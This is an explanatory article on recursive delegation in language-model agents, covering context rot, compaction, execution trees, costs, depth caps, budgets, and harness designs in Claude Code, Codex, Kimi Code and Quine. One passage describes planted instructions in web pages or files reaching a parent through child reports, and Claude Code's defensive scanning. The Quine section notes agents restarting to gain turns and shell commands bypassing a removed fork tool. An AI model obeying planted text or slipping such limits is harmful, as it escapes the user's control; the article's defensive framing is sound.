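# Recursive delegation in language-model agents: child agents, parallel subtasks and shared stores

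## Why an agent hands work to other agents

In recursive delegation, a language-model agent starts other agents, gives each of them part of a task and combines what they return. Those agents may start others in turn. Developers use this arrangement for work that a single agent does badly or cannot finish, such as searching hundreds of web pages, changing large codebases or answering questions about whole document collections. By late 2026 it was an ordinary feature of commercial products. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model it released that November, the model can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents, or even more than a thousand.

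Most of the case for delegating rests on one limitation, which is how much text a model can use well at one time.

### The agent's loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token of English averages about four characters. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to delegate, equates 240,000 characters with roughly 60,000 tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and it has to hold the instructions, the input and whatever the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation lists a window of one million tokens. Open models from around the start of 2026 had windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

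An agent is a model that runs in a loop. At each turn the model reads its whole context, writes some text and calls a tool: a web search, say, or a command, or an edit to a file. The program around the model, known as the harness, executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the next turn begins. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, write this down formally. From the context cₜ at turn t, the model produces a response rₜ, a choice of tool kₜ and the arguments xₜ for that tool. The harness runs the tool and obtains an output oₜ. The next context is then

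cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ (rₜ, kₜ, xₜ, oₜ)

where ⊕ means "append". Nothing in this rule ever removes anything. If a search at turn 12 led nowhere, the model still has its results in front of it at turn 200.

That matters little for a task of ten turns but a great deal for a long-horizon task, which takes hours of work and hundreds or thousands of steps, with later steps depending on what early ones found or decided. In a recent example from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Much more ordinary jobs are already long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem for one coding model on a set of software tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, presumably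 because the count includes the history each time the model rereads it.

### Context rot

A larger context window does not remove the need to delegate, because models do not use all of it equally well. Their accuracy declines as the context fills, which is usually called context rot. The term spread with *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber from the database company Chroma. They tested 18 models, holding task difficulty constant while varying the amount of surrounding text. In the main task, the model had to find the one sentence that answered a question in a long run of essays or scientific papers. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the sentence resembled the question less. Adding a single similar but wrong sentence nearby was enough to lower accuracy.

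Those models are old, and the strongest current ones handle long inputs better. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, with help from its own notes. Performance still declines somewhat as inputs grow. Agentpedia, a website that relays figures from Anthropic's technical documentation, gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 91.1 on a graph-search test with 256,000 tokens of input and 79.4 with a million. Part of that drop comes from a harder problem rather than rot, because a longer input in this test means a larger graph, a flaw Hong and colleagues had already pointed out. On an easier task from the same test, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

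Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives two reasons why models handle long contexts less well. In a transformer model, every token can attend to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs and the model's attention spreads thinner as n grows. The training data also contains far more short texts than long ones.

The problem is worse for an agent than these tests suggest, because its context often fills with its own failed work. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four open models on three benchmarks of difficult search questions. As the runs grew longer, the models increasingly stopped without an answer or gave a wrong answer while noting their own doubts, long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of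 these two ways, and prompting the model to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%. Among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps generally failed more often. The survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a similar result for agents that operate websites, whose success rates could drop from 40 to 50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, disagrees about the cause, concluding that the number of dependent steps lowers success and the length of the context does not. If each step of a task succeeds with probability r, and one error spoils the result, then a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At r = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. Mittal tested nine models on artificial chores, such as keeping several account balances correct through a series of operations,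 under three conditions: one instruction per turn with the full history kept, the same instructions with a shortened history, and all the instructions in a single turn. Success fell with the number of steps in every condition, and it fell fastest with the shortened history.

The models were mostly small or old, and the tasks were ones where nearly everything in the history is needed later. In a web search, by contrast, most of the history is dead ends. Clearing the context probably helps when most of it is useless and hurts when later steps depend on it, so both findings would be right for their own kind of task. Delegating to a new agent with an empty context leaves the useless material behind, but it doesn't shorten a chain of a thousand dependent steps.

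### Compaction, the main alternative

An agent with a full context can use compaction instead of handing work to other agents. The model summarizes its history, and the harness replaces the history with the summary so the agent can continue. During compaction, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, drops redundant tool outputs, and reloads the five files it used most recently.

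Nobody knows at the time of a summary what will matter later. Li and colleagues show a search run in which the model had verified four facts that together pointed to the answer, "Medusa mushroom". A scheduled summary removed those facts, and the model guessed "Morel Mushroom". They also tracked a small model through twelve rounds of scheduled summaries on competition mathematics. The summaries turned 1,486 wrong answers into right ones and 1,009 right answers into wrong ones. Timing the summaries with a short checklist raised accuracy on search tasks by 5 to 9 points compared with never summarizing, at 30 to 70% lower cost per question.

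Xia and colleagues found that delegation helped one model more than compaction did, and helped another less. Averaged over their three search benchmarks, Qwen3.5's accuracy was 54.4% with its history left unchanged, at most 60.7% with compaction and 64.9% when it could hand subtasks to other agents. GLM-4.7, which is weaker at this kind of work, went from 51.8% to as much as 60.4% with compaction but only 57.5% with delegation. Part of the gain from each method probably comes from more searching. On BrowseComp, delegation raised Qwen3.5's average from 22 tool calls to 57, and compaction raised it about as much.

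### A small execution tree

Compaction shortens a history that the model has already read. Delegation keeps most of the text out of that history to begin with. Suppose a user writes: "Our sales totals have been wrong since March. Find out why and fix it." The agents might divide the work like this:

```
root: find out why the totals are wrong, and fix it
├── A: list changes to the reporting code since 1 March
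└── B: check the sales records for March
    ├── B1: check the records from the web shop
    └── B2: check the records from the stores
```

The agent that receives the user's task is the root agent. It is the parent of A and B, which are its children (many sources call them "subagents"). B is also the parent of B1 and B2. The whole structure is the execution tree, and its depth is the number of levels of delegation below the root, here 2. With a depth limit of 1, B could not have started B1 and B2 and would have had to check all the records itself.

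A parent gives each child a brief that states what to do, within what limits, and what to return. The child sends back a report when it finishes. B2 might open forty files, run a dozen queries, and report one sentence: "Store 14's sales appear twice from 3 March onward." B passes this on, along with B1's finding that the web shop's records are clean. A reports that a programmer changed the import of store files on 2 March. The root combines the two reports and repairs the import without having seen a sales record. In the notation of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, the child's context starts from the input xₜ that the parent supplies, and the parent's context gains only the child's last response.

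### The arithmetic

An agent that reads 50 documents of 20,000 tokens each takes in 50 × 20,000 = 1,000,000 tokens, which fills the entire window of Claude Fable 5 and leaves no room for the question or the answer. If 50 children each read one document and report in 1,500 tokens, within the 1,000 to 2,000 that Anthropic gives as the usual length, the root reads only 50 × 1,500 = 75,000 tokens. No agent in the tree then has a context much longer than that. The number of token pairs also falls, from 10¹² for the single agent to about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for the root and all its children together, roughly a fortieth as many.

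The children still read a million tokens between them, and the root reads another 75,000 in their reports. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, so the children's reading costs $8.00, writing the reports costs $3.00 and the root's reading costs $0.60. The total is $11.60 before the briefs and the final answer. A single agent that opened the documents one at a time would reread the earlier ones at every turn, 24.5 million tokens in all. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million for text that it has stored from the previous turn, so the rereading would add $4.90, for a total of $12.90. If the agent could open everything in one turn, it would pay $8.00. In this example, delegation keeps the context short for about the same price as opening the documents one at a time. Delegation becomes more expensive if the children need common background. A 10,000-token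 introduction to the project in each brief would add half a million tokens, and up to $4.00.

In exchange, the root does not read most of the text. The 75,000 tokens it receives are 7.5% of the original, and each child selected what to leave out without having seen the other 49 documents. Suppose a date in document 7 contradicts a date in document 31. Neither child has a reason to include its date, so the conflict never reaches the root. The 50 documents form 1,225 pairs, and no agent in this tree reads both documents in any pair. The root can send a new child to check the originals, but only if something in the reports prompts it to.

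### Origins

Research on recursive delegation came before the commercial products. In 2022, Decomposed Prompting, by Tushar Khot and colleagues, let one prompt pass part of a problem to other prompts, or call itself on a smaller piece. ADaPT, by Archiki Prasad and colleagues, had a model attempt a task directly, split it only if the attempt failed, and treat each part the same way. In 2024, THREAD let a model spawn child threads while generating its output and wait for their results, and ReDel provided a toolkit for building and inspecting agents that decide for themselves when to delegate. All four systems used models that had not been trained for recursion. In 2025, Recursive Language Models applied recursion to very long inputs, and companies released research tools with parallel agents. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can also start child agents, though Piriyakulkij and colleagues observe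 that developers tend to use these child agents to run work in parallel and less often to keep the parent's context short. In September 2026, OpenAI began offering the Codex harness to other developers as a service, including its child agents and runs that last for days (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026).

### What delegation promises and what it costs

Gandhi and colleagues list three advantages of recursive agents that can each be measured. First, every child starts with a fresh context. Experiments could test whether this gives better answers than one agent with well-timed compaction, and for which models. Second, dividing a task produces smaller problems, which should be easier. But the same model has to choose the division, so experiments could measure how often it chooses one that helps, and whether dividing the parts again helps further. Third, children can run at the same time.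 Experiments could measure how much time this saves when the parent must wait for the slowest child.

A child agent does not see its parent's context, so the parent has to repeat whatever the child needs to know. To measure the effect, Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared child agents with a single agent that loaded the same instructions into its own context, using 64 long tasks. With stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, child agents lowered the longest context on more than 80% of the tasks, but total token use rose substantially. When is the shorter context worth the extra tokens? Reports also lose information, and it is not obvious how often the missing part would have changed the result. Agents that cannot see each other's work may also duplicate or contradict it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which vague briefs led several children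 to run the same searches. How much of the gain from delegation does this cancel out, and does the share grow with the number of agents?

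## How a parent agent starts a child agent

A language model only produces text, so the harness has to start the child agent. The parent writes a request in a format the harness recognizes, and the harness sets up the child, runs it and returns its report to the parent. Much of the design concerns what the child can see and do, and what stops it from starting more children indefinitely.

### One delegation, step by step

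In the sales example, agent B was checking the March records and gave the stores' part to a child, B2. To start B2, B's model writes a call that contains the brief. Before running the call, the harness checks whether B may delegate, whether the kind of child it asked for exists, and whether the tree has room for another agent. If a check fails, B gets an error message and has to do the work itself.

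Otherwise the harness creates a new context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a child in Claude Code normally starts with a system prompt (standing instructions for that kind of child), the brief, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. The new context does not include B's conversation. B2 then runs its own loop with its own tools, and the harness adds B2's last message, the report, to B's context as the result of the call.

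Claude Code scans the child's report before the parent's model reads it, because the child may have read a web page or file with planted text that looks like an instruction. The scan puts a backslash into text that imitates Claude Code's own system messages, and it adds a warning line if the report mentions settings that would turn off permission checks. It doesn't delete any text or determine whether it is malicious. Claude Code also puts a header above the report to tell the parent's model that instructions in the report do not carry the user's authority.

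Claude Code gives the parent an identifier for most children, which the parent can use to send another message to a child that has already reported. The child resumes with its full history, so B could ask B2 which file held the duplicate sales without starting a new child to open all forty files again.

### A tool call or a line of code

In most products, starting a child is a tool call like any other. This example uses the fields of the tool in Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as listed in Moonshot AI's *Agents and Subagents*:

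```
Agent(
    description   = "Check store records",
    subagent_type = "explore",
    prompt        = "Compare each store's March totals with its till
                     records. Do not change any files. Return the stores
                     that differ, and the first date affected."
)
```

The parent's model writes every call separately and reads every report. Providers limit how many tool calls a model can make in one turn, so a large batch takes several turns.

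The other interface makes the child a function in a program that the parent writes. Gandhi and colleagues give their agents a Python session with a function `launch_subagent(goal, ...)`, which can return any Python object: a number, a list or a table as well as text. In simplified form, a parent could write:

```
async def check(store):
    return await launch_subagent(
        goal    = "Compare the March totals with the till records. "
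                  "Return the first date on which they differ, or None.",
        context = read("sales/march/" + store))

dates = await gather(*[check(s) for s in stores])
wrong = {s: d for s, d in zip(stores, dates) if d is not None}

if wrong:
    print(await launch_subagent(
        goal    = "Find out what these stores have in common.",
        context = str(wrong)))
```

Here `gather` starts one child per store and waits for all of them. The parent's model writes only these few lines, even with 400 stores. The answers go into the variable `dates`, and only what the program prints enters the model's context. With separate tool calls, 400 reports of 1,500 tokens each would add 600,000 tokens to that context. At the end, the program starts one more child if the first batch found something, without another turn by the parent's model.

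The drawback is that the parent may never read the individual answers. If a child returns "probably early March" where the program expects a date, the program may use it anyway. Lossless Context Management, the system described in *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), guards against this with a schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must have. The harness checks each answer against the schema and sends mismatches back for correction.

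The parent can also make mistakes in the program. Gandhi and colleagues remind the model in one of their prompts to write `await`, because Python never runs the call without it. Ehrlich and Blackman prefer to have a tool, `agentic_map`, run the loop so that the model doesn't have to write it. The tool takes a file of items and one prompt, starts a child for each item, retries failures and writes the answers to another file. They compare loops written by the model to the GOTO statement of early programming languages, which could express any order of steps but made mistakes easy.

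Other developers have built similar batch tools. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental one, in Codex in May 2026, that started a child for each row of a spreadsheet. If a child ended without reporting, Codex marked that row with an error. *Mental model*, part of a third-party course on Kimi Code, describes a tool that starts up to 128 children by filling in a prompt template from a list. Batch tools suit work where every item needs the same treatment. If the parent has to make a decision after one batch and before the next, it still needs another turn.

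In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) let a parent start child agents through tool calls for one to five items or through a script for more. They tested it on 199 questions about collections of records, some millions of tokens long. They report that every parent wrote a script, but they also list a few runs in which the parent answered without one. They did not try both interfaces on the same questions, so the experiment does not show which gives better answers.

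### What the child inherits

A child agent in Kimi Code sees only what the parent writes in the brief, according to Moonshot AI's *Agents and Sub-Agents*. Child agents in Claude Code usually receive the project's instruction files as well, but the built-in Explore agent, which searches code, starts without them to save time and money. Anthropic advises users to have the parent repeat project rules such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory" in its brief to Explore.

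In the code interface, the parent can choose exactly what material the child receives. For questions about long transcripts, Gandhi and colleagues' function takes a second argument, `context`, in which the parent passes one piece of the text. The version for their crafting game takes a list of items to make, and the children share the parent's inventory, so the parent can immediately use anything a child makes. Similarly, a coding agent's child usually works on the same files as its parent, even when it starts with an empty context, unless the harness gives it a separate copy.

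At the other extreme, a child can inherit the parent's whole history. Claude Code calls this a fork, and since a version from the second half of 2026, it has let the model start one without being asked. A fork is useful when the background would take too long to explain. It can also be cheap because it reuses text that Anthropic has already stored for the parent. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, rereading a fork's 100,000-token history costs $0.02 per turn. If a fresh child had to reopen 50,000 tokens of files, reading them would cost $0.40 the first time and $0.01 on each later turn, so the fork would be cheaper for nearly 40 turns.

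However, a fork lacks one of the main benefits of delegation, which is a clean context. It starts with a long context full of the parent's dead ends, so context rot should affect it about as much as the parent. The parent still benefits because the fork's tool calls stay out of its context. Forks seem best suited to short jobs that depend on most of the conversation, such as drafting tests for code the parent has just written.

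### What the child may not do

Harnesses usually give a child fewer tools than its parent. In Claude Code, children other than forks cannot use the tool for asking the user questions, and those that run in the background get fewer built-in tools. The Explore child can read files but not edit them. Kimi Code's planning child does not even have a shell for running commands.

A child mostly inherits its parent's permissions. In Codex, this includes the sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands may access. If the user has changed these settings during the session, the changes override the child's own configuration file. When a Codex run cannot ask the user for a new approval, the action that needs it fails and the parent receives the error. In Claude Code, a child can skip permission prompts only if the main conversation does.

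Inherited approvals save the user from approving the same command for every child, but they may also cover uses the user did not have in mind. In Kimi Code, an "always allow" rule that the user accepted for the root agent applies to all the children it starts. In Claude Code, a lasting answer to one child's request applies to the whole session. Claude Code does not treat any message from an agent as the user's consent, so a parent can redirect a child, but agents cannot approve each other's actions.

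### Depth caps and budgets

The simplest way to stop endless delegation is a depth cap. Claude Code removes the delegation tool from ordinary children at the lowest permitted level. The agent program OpenClaw does the same, and by default it also limits each agent to five active children at a time. With three levels, that limit still permits 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 active agents below the root.

The tree of agents is sure to be finite if its depth is limited and each agent can start only a limited number of children. A depth cap and a limit on how many agents run at once are not enough, because an agent could keep starting children at depth 1 forever, each after the last one finishes. When children are tool calls, a limit on turns normally limits how many an agent can start. When they are functions in a program, the program also needs a time limit, because a faulty loop could start children without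 end within a single turn.

A finite tree of agents can still be far too large to run. In the crafting game, Gandhi and colleagues gave each agent 25 steps and allowed six levels of delegation during training. If every agent started one child per step, the lowest level alone would contain 25⁶ agents, or about 244 million. The actual trees stayed small because the agents started far fewer children than the limits allowed.

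A budget for the whole tree gives firmer protection. If all agents share a budget of B tokens and each needs at least m tokens to start, the tree can contain at most B/m agents, whatever its shape. With 10 million tokens and a minimum of 5,000, that is 2,000 agents. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), an article on a developer's blog, describes such a budget in Codex, which counts tokens across all agents and aborts the run when the budget is used up. Aborting can waste nearly finished work. When a child in Claude Code reaches its turn limit, the harness instead returns the child's work so far, marked as partial, and the parent can let the child continue.

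### Quine: a turn limit and 36 agents

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs every agent as an operating-system process, a running program that the system keeps separate from all others. A child receives its task as a command-line argument and its data through standard input. It writes its result to standard output and ends with an exit code, where 0 means success. The model has four tools: `sh` runs a shell command, `fork` starts a child, `exec` restarts the agent with the same task and an empty context apart from any notes it saved, and `exit` ends the agent. Quine's `fork` gives the child its own context window, whereas a fork in Claude Code starts with a copy of the parent's history.

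In one exploratory run, an agent had 8 turns to find any file with non-random content among 1,000. It listed the directories in its first turn and started ten children in its second, each with its own part of the collection. Some of those children divided their parts again and started 25 more agents, which made 36 agents on three levels, including the root. If each had the same 8 turns, the tree had up to 288 turns in total, and some children used `exec` as they neared their limit, presumably to get more turns. The limit pushed the root to delegate but did not cap the total work. Ke presents the run as a demonstration and does not report whether the agents found such a file.

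Because the agents are processes, the operating system can limit their number and memory use and kill any that exceed the limits. This would stop a runaway tree of agents from overwhelming the computer. These limits offer less protection against a large bill, because the models run on a provider's servers and the local processes spend much of their time waiting for replies.

In Quine, removing the `fork` tool would not be enough to prevent delegation, because an agent with a shell can start another agent by running `./quine`. The same should be true of any child that has a shell on a computer where some command starts an agent, unless the permission rules block that command.

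### Does the rule in Lossless Context Management guarantee an end?

Volt, Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, uses a rule instead of a depth cap to prevent endless delegation, in which each agent passes its entire task to a child and none does any work. To delegate, a child must fill in two extra fields: `delegated_scope`, the part it hands over, and `kept_work`, the part it will still do itself. If it cannot name anything it keeps, the harness rejects the call and instructs it to do the work directly. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that responsibility therefore shrinks at every level, so delegation must eventually stop even without a depth cap.

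The argument would work if the harness could measure each task's size as a positive whole number and every delegated task were smaller than the task it came from. A chain that starts at size n could then contain at most n − 1 delegations, because the size cannot fall below 1. But the two fields contain only descriptions written by the model, and Ehrlich and Blackman describe no measure of task size.

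An agent can name some work to keep, as the rule requires, and still hand over a task as large as its own. For example, a child asked to write a market analysis might delegate "write the market analysis" and keep "check the result". The next agent might delegate "write a draft of the analysis" and keep "check the draft", and its child can do the same, so none of these agents writes any of the analysis. Requiring each task to be smaller than the last would not guarantee that delegation ends either, because task sizes can shrink forever (1, ½, ¼ and so on). There must also be a smallest task that an agent cannot divide.

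The rule also has two harmless exemptions. The root agent is exempt, which adds only one level, and so are read-only explorers, which cannot start children. A more important exemption applies when an agent starts two or more children together, on the grounds that siblings do not form a chain. But chains still form if those children can split their work the same way. If each agent starts two children with its own unchanged task, level 20 contains 2²⁰ agents, more than a million.

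Ehrlich and Blackman state that child agents started by the tool `agentic_map` can call it themselves. An agent could pass the tool its whole task as a single-item list, and the child could do the same. They report that nested calls have not continued indefinitely in their use, probably because each level works on something smaller, such as the files within one repository. That is a plausible account of how models usually behave, but the harness does not require a child's task to be smaller than its parent's.

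The rule blocks the most obvious failure, in which an agent hands over all its work and keeps nothing, and it makes the model state how the work is divided before delegating, but it does not guarantee termination. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation. However, the evaluation consisted of questions about long lists of items, which Volt mostly processed through single model calls that cannot delegate, so the rule probably had little effect. A stricter version could require each child's list of files to be a proper subset of its parent's, which would guarantee that delegation ends. It would not help with a task like "find out why the totals are wrong", which has no list to divide. Such tasks still need a depth cap and a total budget.

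### Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code

Claude Code has allowed children to start their own children since June 2026, at first to a depth of five levels. By late November Anthropic had set the default limit to three levels, which users can change. Normally, at most 20 children can run at once, but there is no limit on the total over a session. Users can define their own kinds of children in text files that give a name, a description, instructions and, optionally, a list of tools, a model and a turn limit. The parent uses the descriptions to decide which kind to start. A child that starts its own children usually waits for their reports before it finishes.

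Codex began with stricter limits. In May 2026 its default depth was 1, with at most six agents open at once. OpenAI advised users to keep that depth unless they needed recursion, because at greater depths general instructions to delegate could set off repeated rounds of new agents. By September, OpenAI listed a setting for the number of open agents but no longer listed one for depth. Codex normally delegates only when the user or the project's instructions ask for it. ChatGPT Work shares the feature, and at its highest reasoning level, Ultra, it can also delegate without being asked.

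In Kimi Code, Moonshot AI limits the depth of delegation with lists of the children an agent may start. The root can start three built-in kinds of agent, for coding, exploring and planning, which cannot delegate. It can also start custom agents defined by users, which by default can start only the built-in kinds. A chain can then have at most two delegations, from the root to a custom agent and then to a built-in one. Unlike the rule in Lossless Context Management, this guarantees that every chain ends, because the harness checks the kind of child rather than a description of its task. Users can extend a custom agent's list, but the guarantee no longer holds if they add the agent itself.

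## Whether to delegate, and how to divide the task

Depth caps and budgets limit how much an agent can delegate. Within those limits, the developer or the model must still decide whether a task is worth delegating, where to divide it and what each child needs to know. Developers disagree about how often delegation helps, partly because they divide the work differently.

### Different jobs or different material

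A parent can give its children different jobs, or the same job on different material. In the sales example, the root gave A and B different jobs, and B then divided the material between B1 and B2.

Dividing the material is usually easier than dividing the task into different jobs, which requires the model to predict which jobs will depend on each other, often before it has seen much of the material. When the material is divided, all the children can work from one brief, and a program can check that the pieces cover the whole. Combining the answers is simple if the parent wants a count, a maximum or a list of faulty files. It is harder if the answer depends on two pieces at once, as with the conflicting dates in documents 7 and 31 of the earlier example.

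Some ways of dividing a task give every agent the same work. Lecture slides from UT Austin show sixteen agents that each run the same loop, fixing the first failure until the operating system's kernel boots. Every agent sees the same bug and edits the same code, so each one invalidates the others' work. In the slides' better example, one agent repairs a parser and another repairs the documentation, each with its own inputs, outputs and checks.

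### Planning at the start or after a failure

The simplest procedure is to write a complete plan at the start and then carry it out. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) showed the weakness of this procedure with a chore in a text game. A model asked to put a clean mug on a desk plans to find a mug, clean it and put it on the desk. If the mug is somewhere unexpected, the search fails, and so does the rest of the plan. Nothing available when the plan was written showed that finding the mug would be the hard part.

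ADaPT therefore plans only after an attempt fails. An agent called the executor tries the whole task and ends by writing "task completed" or "task failed". If it fails, a planner splits the task into three to five steps and joins them with AND if all must succeed, or with OR if one is enough. "Find a mug" might become "find a mug on the countertop OR find a mug in the cabinet". The program then treats each step as a new task, down to a fixed depth.

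Prasad and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare ADaPT with several other methods. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by ADaPT and by the four other methods they tested in all three settings.

| Method | Household chores (ALFWorld) | Online shopping (WebShop) | Crafting game (TextCraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no plan | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Fixed plan | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Repeated attempts, no plan | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
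| Repeated attempts with notes on earlier failures (Reflexion) | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

In the shopping test, agents with a fixed plan did much worse than agents with no plan. Repeating the whole task helped little, and repeating it with notes on earlier failures helped more but still did much worse than ADaPT on the household chores and the crafting game. ADaPT's gain therefore probably did not come only from having more attempts. The comparison is not quite equal, though, because on the chores the agents that repeated the task had three attempts, while ADaPT, with three levels and up to five steps per plan, could make up to 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 attempts at the task and its parts.

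Waiting for a failure uses tokens on the failed attempt, which may also leave changes behind. Those changes matter more in a company's database than in a game. The method also relies on the model to detect its own failures, though in these games its judgments of success or failure closely matched the true results.

### ReCAP: plan ahead, then revise

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAP*, combine a plan made at the start with a revision after every step. In simplified form, with C as the model's context, the procedure is:

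```
recap(C):
    thought, tasks = plan(C)
    while tasks is not empty:
        if tasks[0] is a single action:
            run it and add the result to C
        else:
            C = recap(C + thought + tasks + tasks[0])
        add thought and tasks[1:] to C
        thought, tasks = refine(C)
    return C
```

Suppose the task is to make a cheeseburger with lettuce. The model lists all the subtasks: cook the patty, slice the lettuce, assemble the burger. Cooking the patty takes several actions, so the procedure calls itself, and the model lists and carries out the smaller steps. The program then puts the parent's last thought and remaining list, "slice the lettuce, assemble the burger", back at the end of the context. The model revises that list based on what has happened and starts on its new first item.

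Putting the plan back matters because the program deletes all but the most recent exchanges, typically the last 64. Restoring the plan also helps the model notice when it is stuck. In one run, a lettuce lay on the board where the agent needed to cut an onion. An ordinary agent kept stacking the onion on the lettuce and taking it off, while the agent using ReCAP moved the lettuce to a table.

Zhang and colleagues tested ReCAP with GPT-4o on Robotouille, a cooking game in which the shortest solutions range from 10 to 82 actions. When every action finished immediately, ReCAP completed 70% of runs, against 38% for an ordinary agent loop and 40% for their own adaptation of ADaPT. When cooking took time and the agent could do other things meanwhile, ReCAP completed 53%, the ordinary loop 24% and ADaPT 14%. The advantage was smaller on short tasks. ReCAP completed 91% of the ALFWorld chores, against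 84% for the ordinary loop, and the two tied at 63.5% on a fact-checking task that took at most ten steps. The 134 ALFWorld chores cost $118.40 with ReCAP and $37.89 with the ordinary loop, or about $8.60 for each additional success.

ReCAP has no child agents because every level of the plan shares one context. Zhang and colleagues argue that the separate contexts in ADaPT break up information that the levels need from each other. Their results are consistent with this argument but don't show that separate contexts cause the difference, because ReCAP also plans and revises differently. A smaller test on one recipe was more specific. Success fell from 80% to 55% when the program restored the list of subtasks without the reasoning behind it.

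A parent with child agents could use the same loop. It would keep its list, delegate the first item, and use the child's report to revise the remaining items. Following this loop strictly allows only one child at a time. A parent could relax it by starting several children at once for items that clearly do not depend on each other, then revising the list when they have all reported.

### Fixed roles or a division chosen during the run

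In ADaPT and ReCAP, the model decides how to divide the task during the run. A developer can instead define the children in advance, for example as a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes an experiment with those roles in which the children used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The tester did not know why the programmer had made certain choices, and every handover lost some of the explanation.

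Anthropic advises dividing a task by context, meaning by what each agent has to know. The agent that plans and writes a feature should also test it, because it has already read the relevant code. Separate children can research the Asian and European markets, or work on the two sides of a program if the interface between them is already settled.

Fixed roles help when one agent would otherwise have too many tools. A single agent with more than 40 tools for customer records, marketing and messaging often picks the wrong tool, so Anthropic recommends giving each area to a child with its own small set. Roles also help when instructions conflict, as they might for an agent that has to be patient with customers and strict about code. Anthropic combines fixed roles with the model's own choices in Claude Code, where developers can define the kinds of children and the model chooses among them during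 the run.

### What a brief has to contain

A child agent that starts with an empty context depends on its brief. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that children given only an instruction tended to search aimlessly or to investigate facts the parent had already settled. Their web-research harness instructs the parent to write the brief as if to a new collaborator. The brief should cover what to investigate, why it matters to the larger question, what to return, what the parent already knows, what remains uncertain and which leads the parent has ruled out. It should also separate guesses from established facts.

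For the store records in the sales example, a poor brief would be:

```
Check the store sales records for March.
```

The child could reasonably look for missing files, unusual prices or spelling mistakes. A good brief for the same subtask might be:

```
Find out whether the stores' sales records for March are wrong.

Why:     The company's totals have been wrong since March. We need to
         know whether the fault is in the records or in the report.
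Known:   The totals are too high. February's totals are correct.
Unknown: Whether all stores are affected. Duplicate entries are one
         possible cause, but nobody has checked.
Ruled out: Currency conversion.
Scope:   Read only the store records and till records. Another agent
         is checking the web shop. Do not change any files.
Return:  The stores affected, the first date, and the file and line
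         behind each finding. List anything you could not check.
```

The last line matches another of Lan and colleagues' rules, that a child must give a source for every important conclusion because the parent cannot see how the child reached it. The parent still decides which lead to follow and when to stop, and it must verify any finding that would change the direction of the research.

In one published run, the question described an unnamed Australian motorway through seven clues. The parent gave three children different clues to research, and all three identified the motorway as the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The parent then found that the consortium building the motorway was not the one that had built the railway in one of the clues, although the company Fulton Hogan belonged to both. It assigned two more children to check that connection and the funding.

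The run did not follow the rules perfectly. The brief about Fulton Hogan contains three precise questions and suggested searches, but it never mentions the puzzle, so the child could not tell why the answers mattered. The final explanation was correct about the motorway but dated its name to August 2025, even though it also quoted a parliamentary answer from 2021 that used the name. Sources make such an error easier to find, but someone still has to compare them.

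Lan and colleagues tested the rules on 200 BrowseComp questions with DeepSeek V3.2, before training their own model on such runs. DeepSeek scored 47.7% without a delegation tool, 50.0% with the tool and a bare description of its parameters, and 57.7% with the full harness. The 2.3-point gain could easily be chance. The larger gain with the full harness probably isn't, but better briefs may account for only part of it, because the harness also includes instructions to delegate more and to compare candidate answers side by side.

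### Cognition's objection, and its revision

Even a careful brief leaves out decisions that the parent did not foresee. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for this reason in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that developers should by default avoid dividing work among agents. In Yan's example, one child builds the background for a copy of Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The first child might misunderstand and build a background in the style of Super Mario. Sharing the full history of the task would help with that, but the two children could still choose different visual styles because neither sees what the other is doing.

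Actions contain unstated decisions. For example, an agent that writes code also chooses a style, a pattern and a way of handling unusual cases, and two agents may choose differently. The risk of conflict grows quickly with the number of children that write. Ten children form 45 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 2% chance of a damaging conflict, the chance of no conflict would be 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40%. Yan recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, with another model to compress its history when the task is very long.

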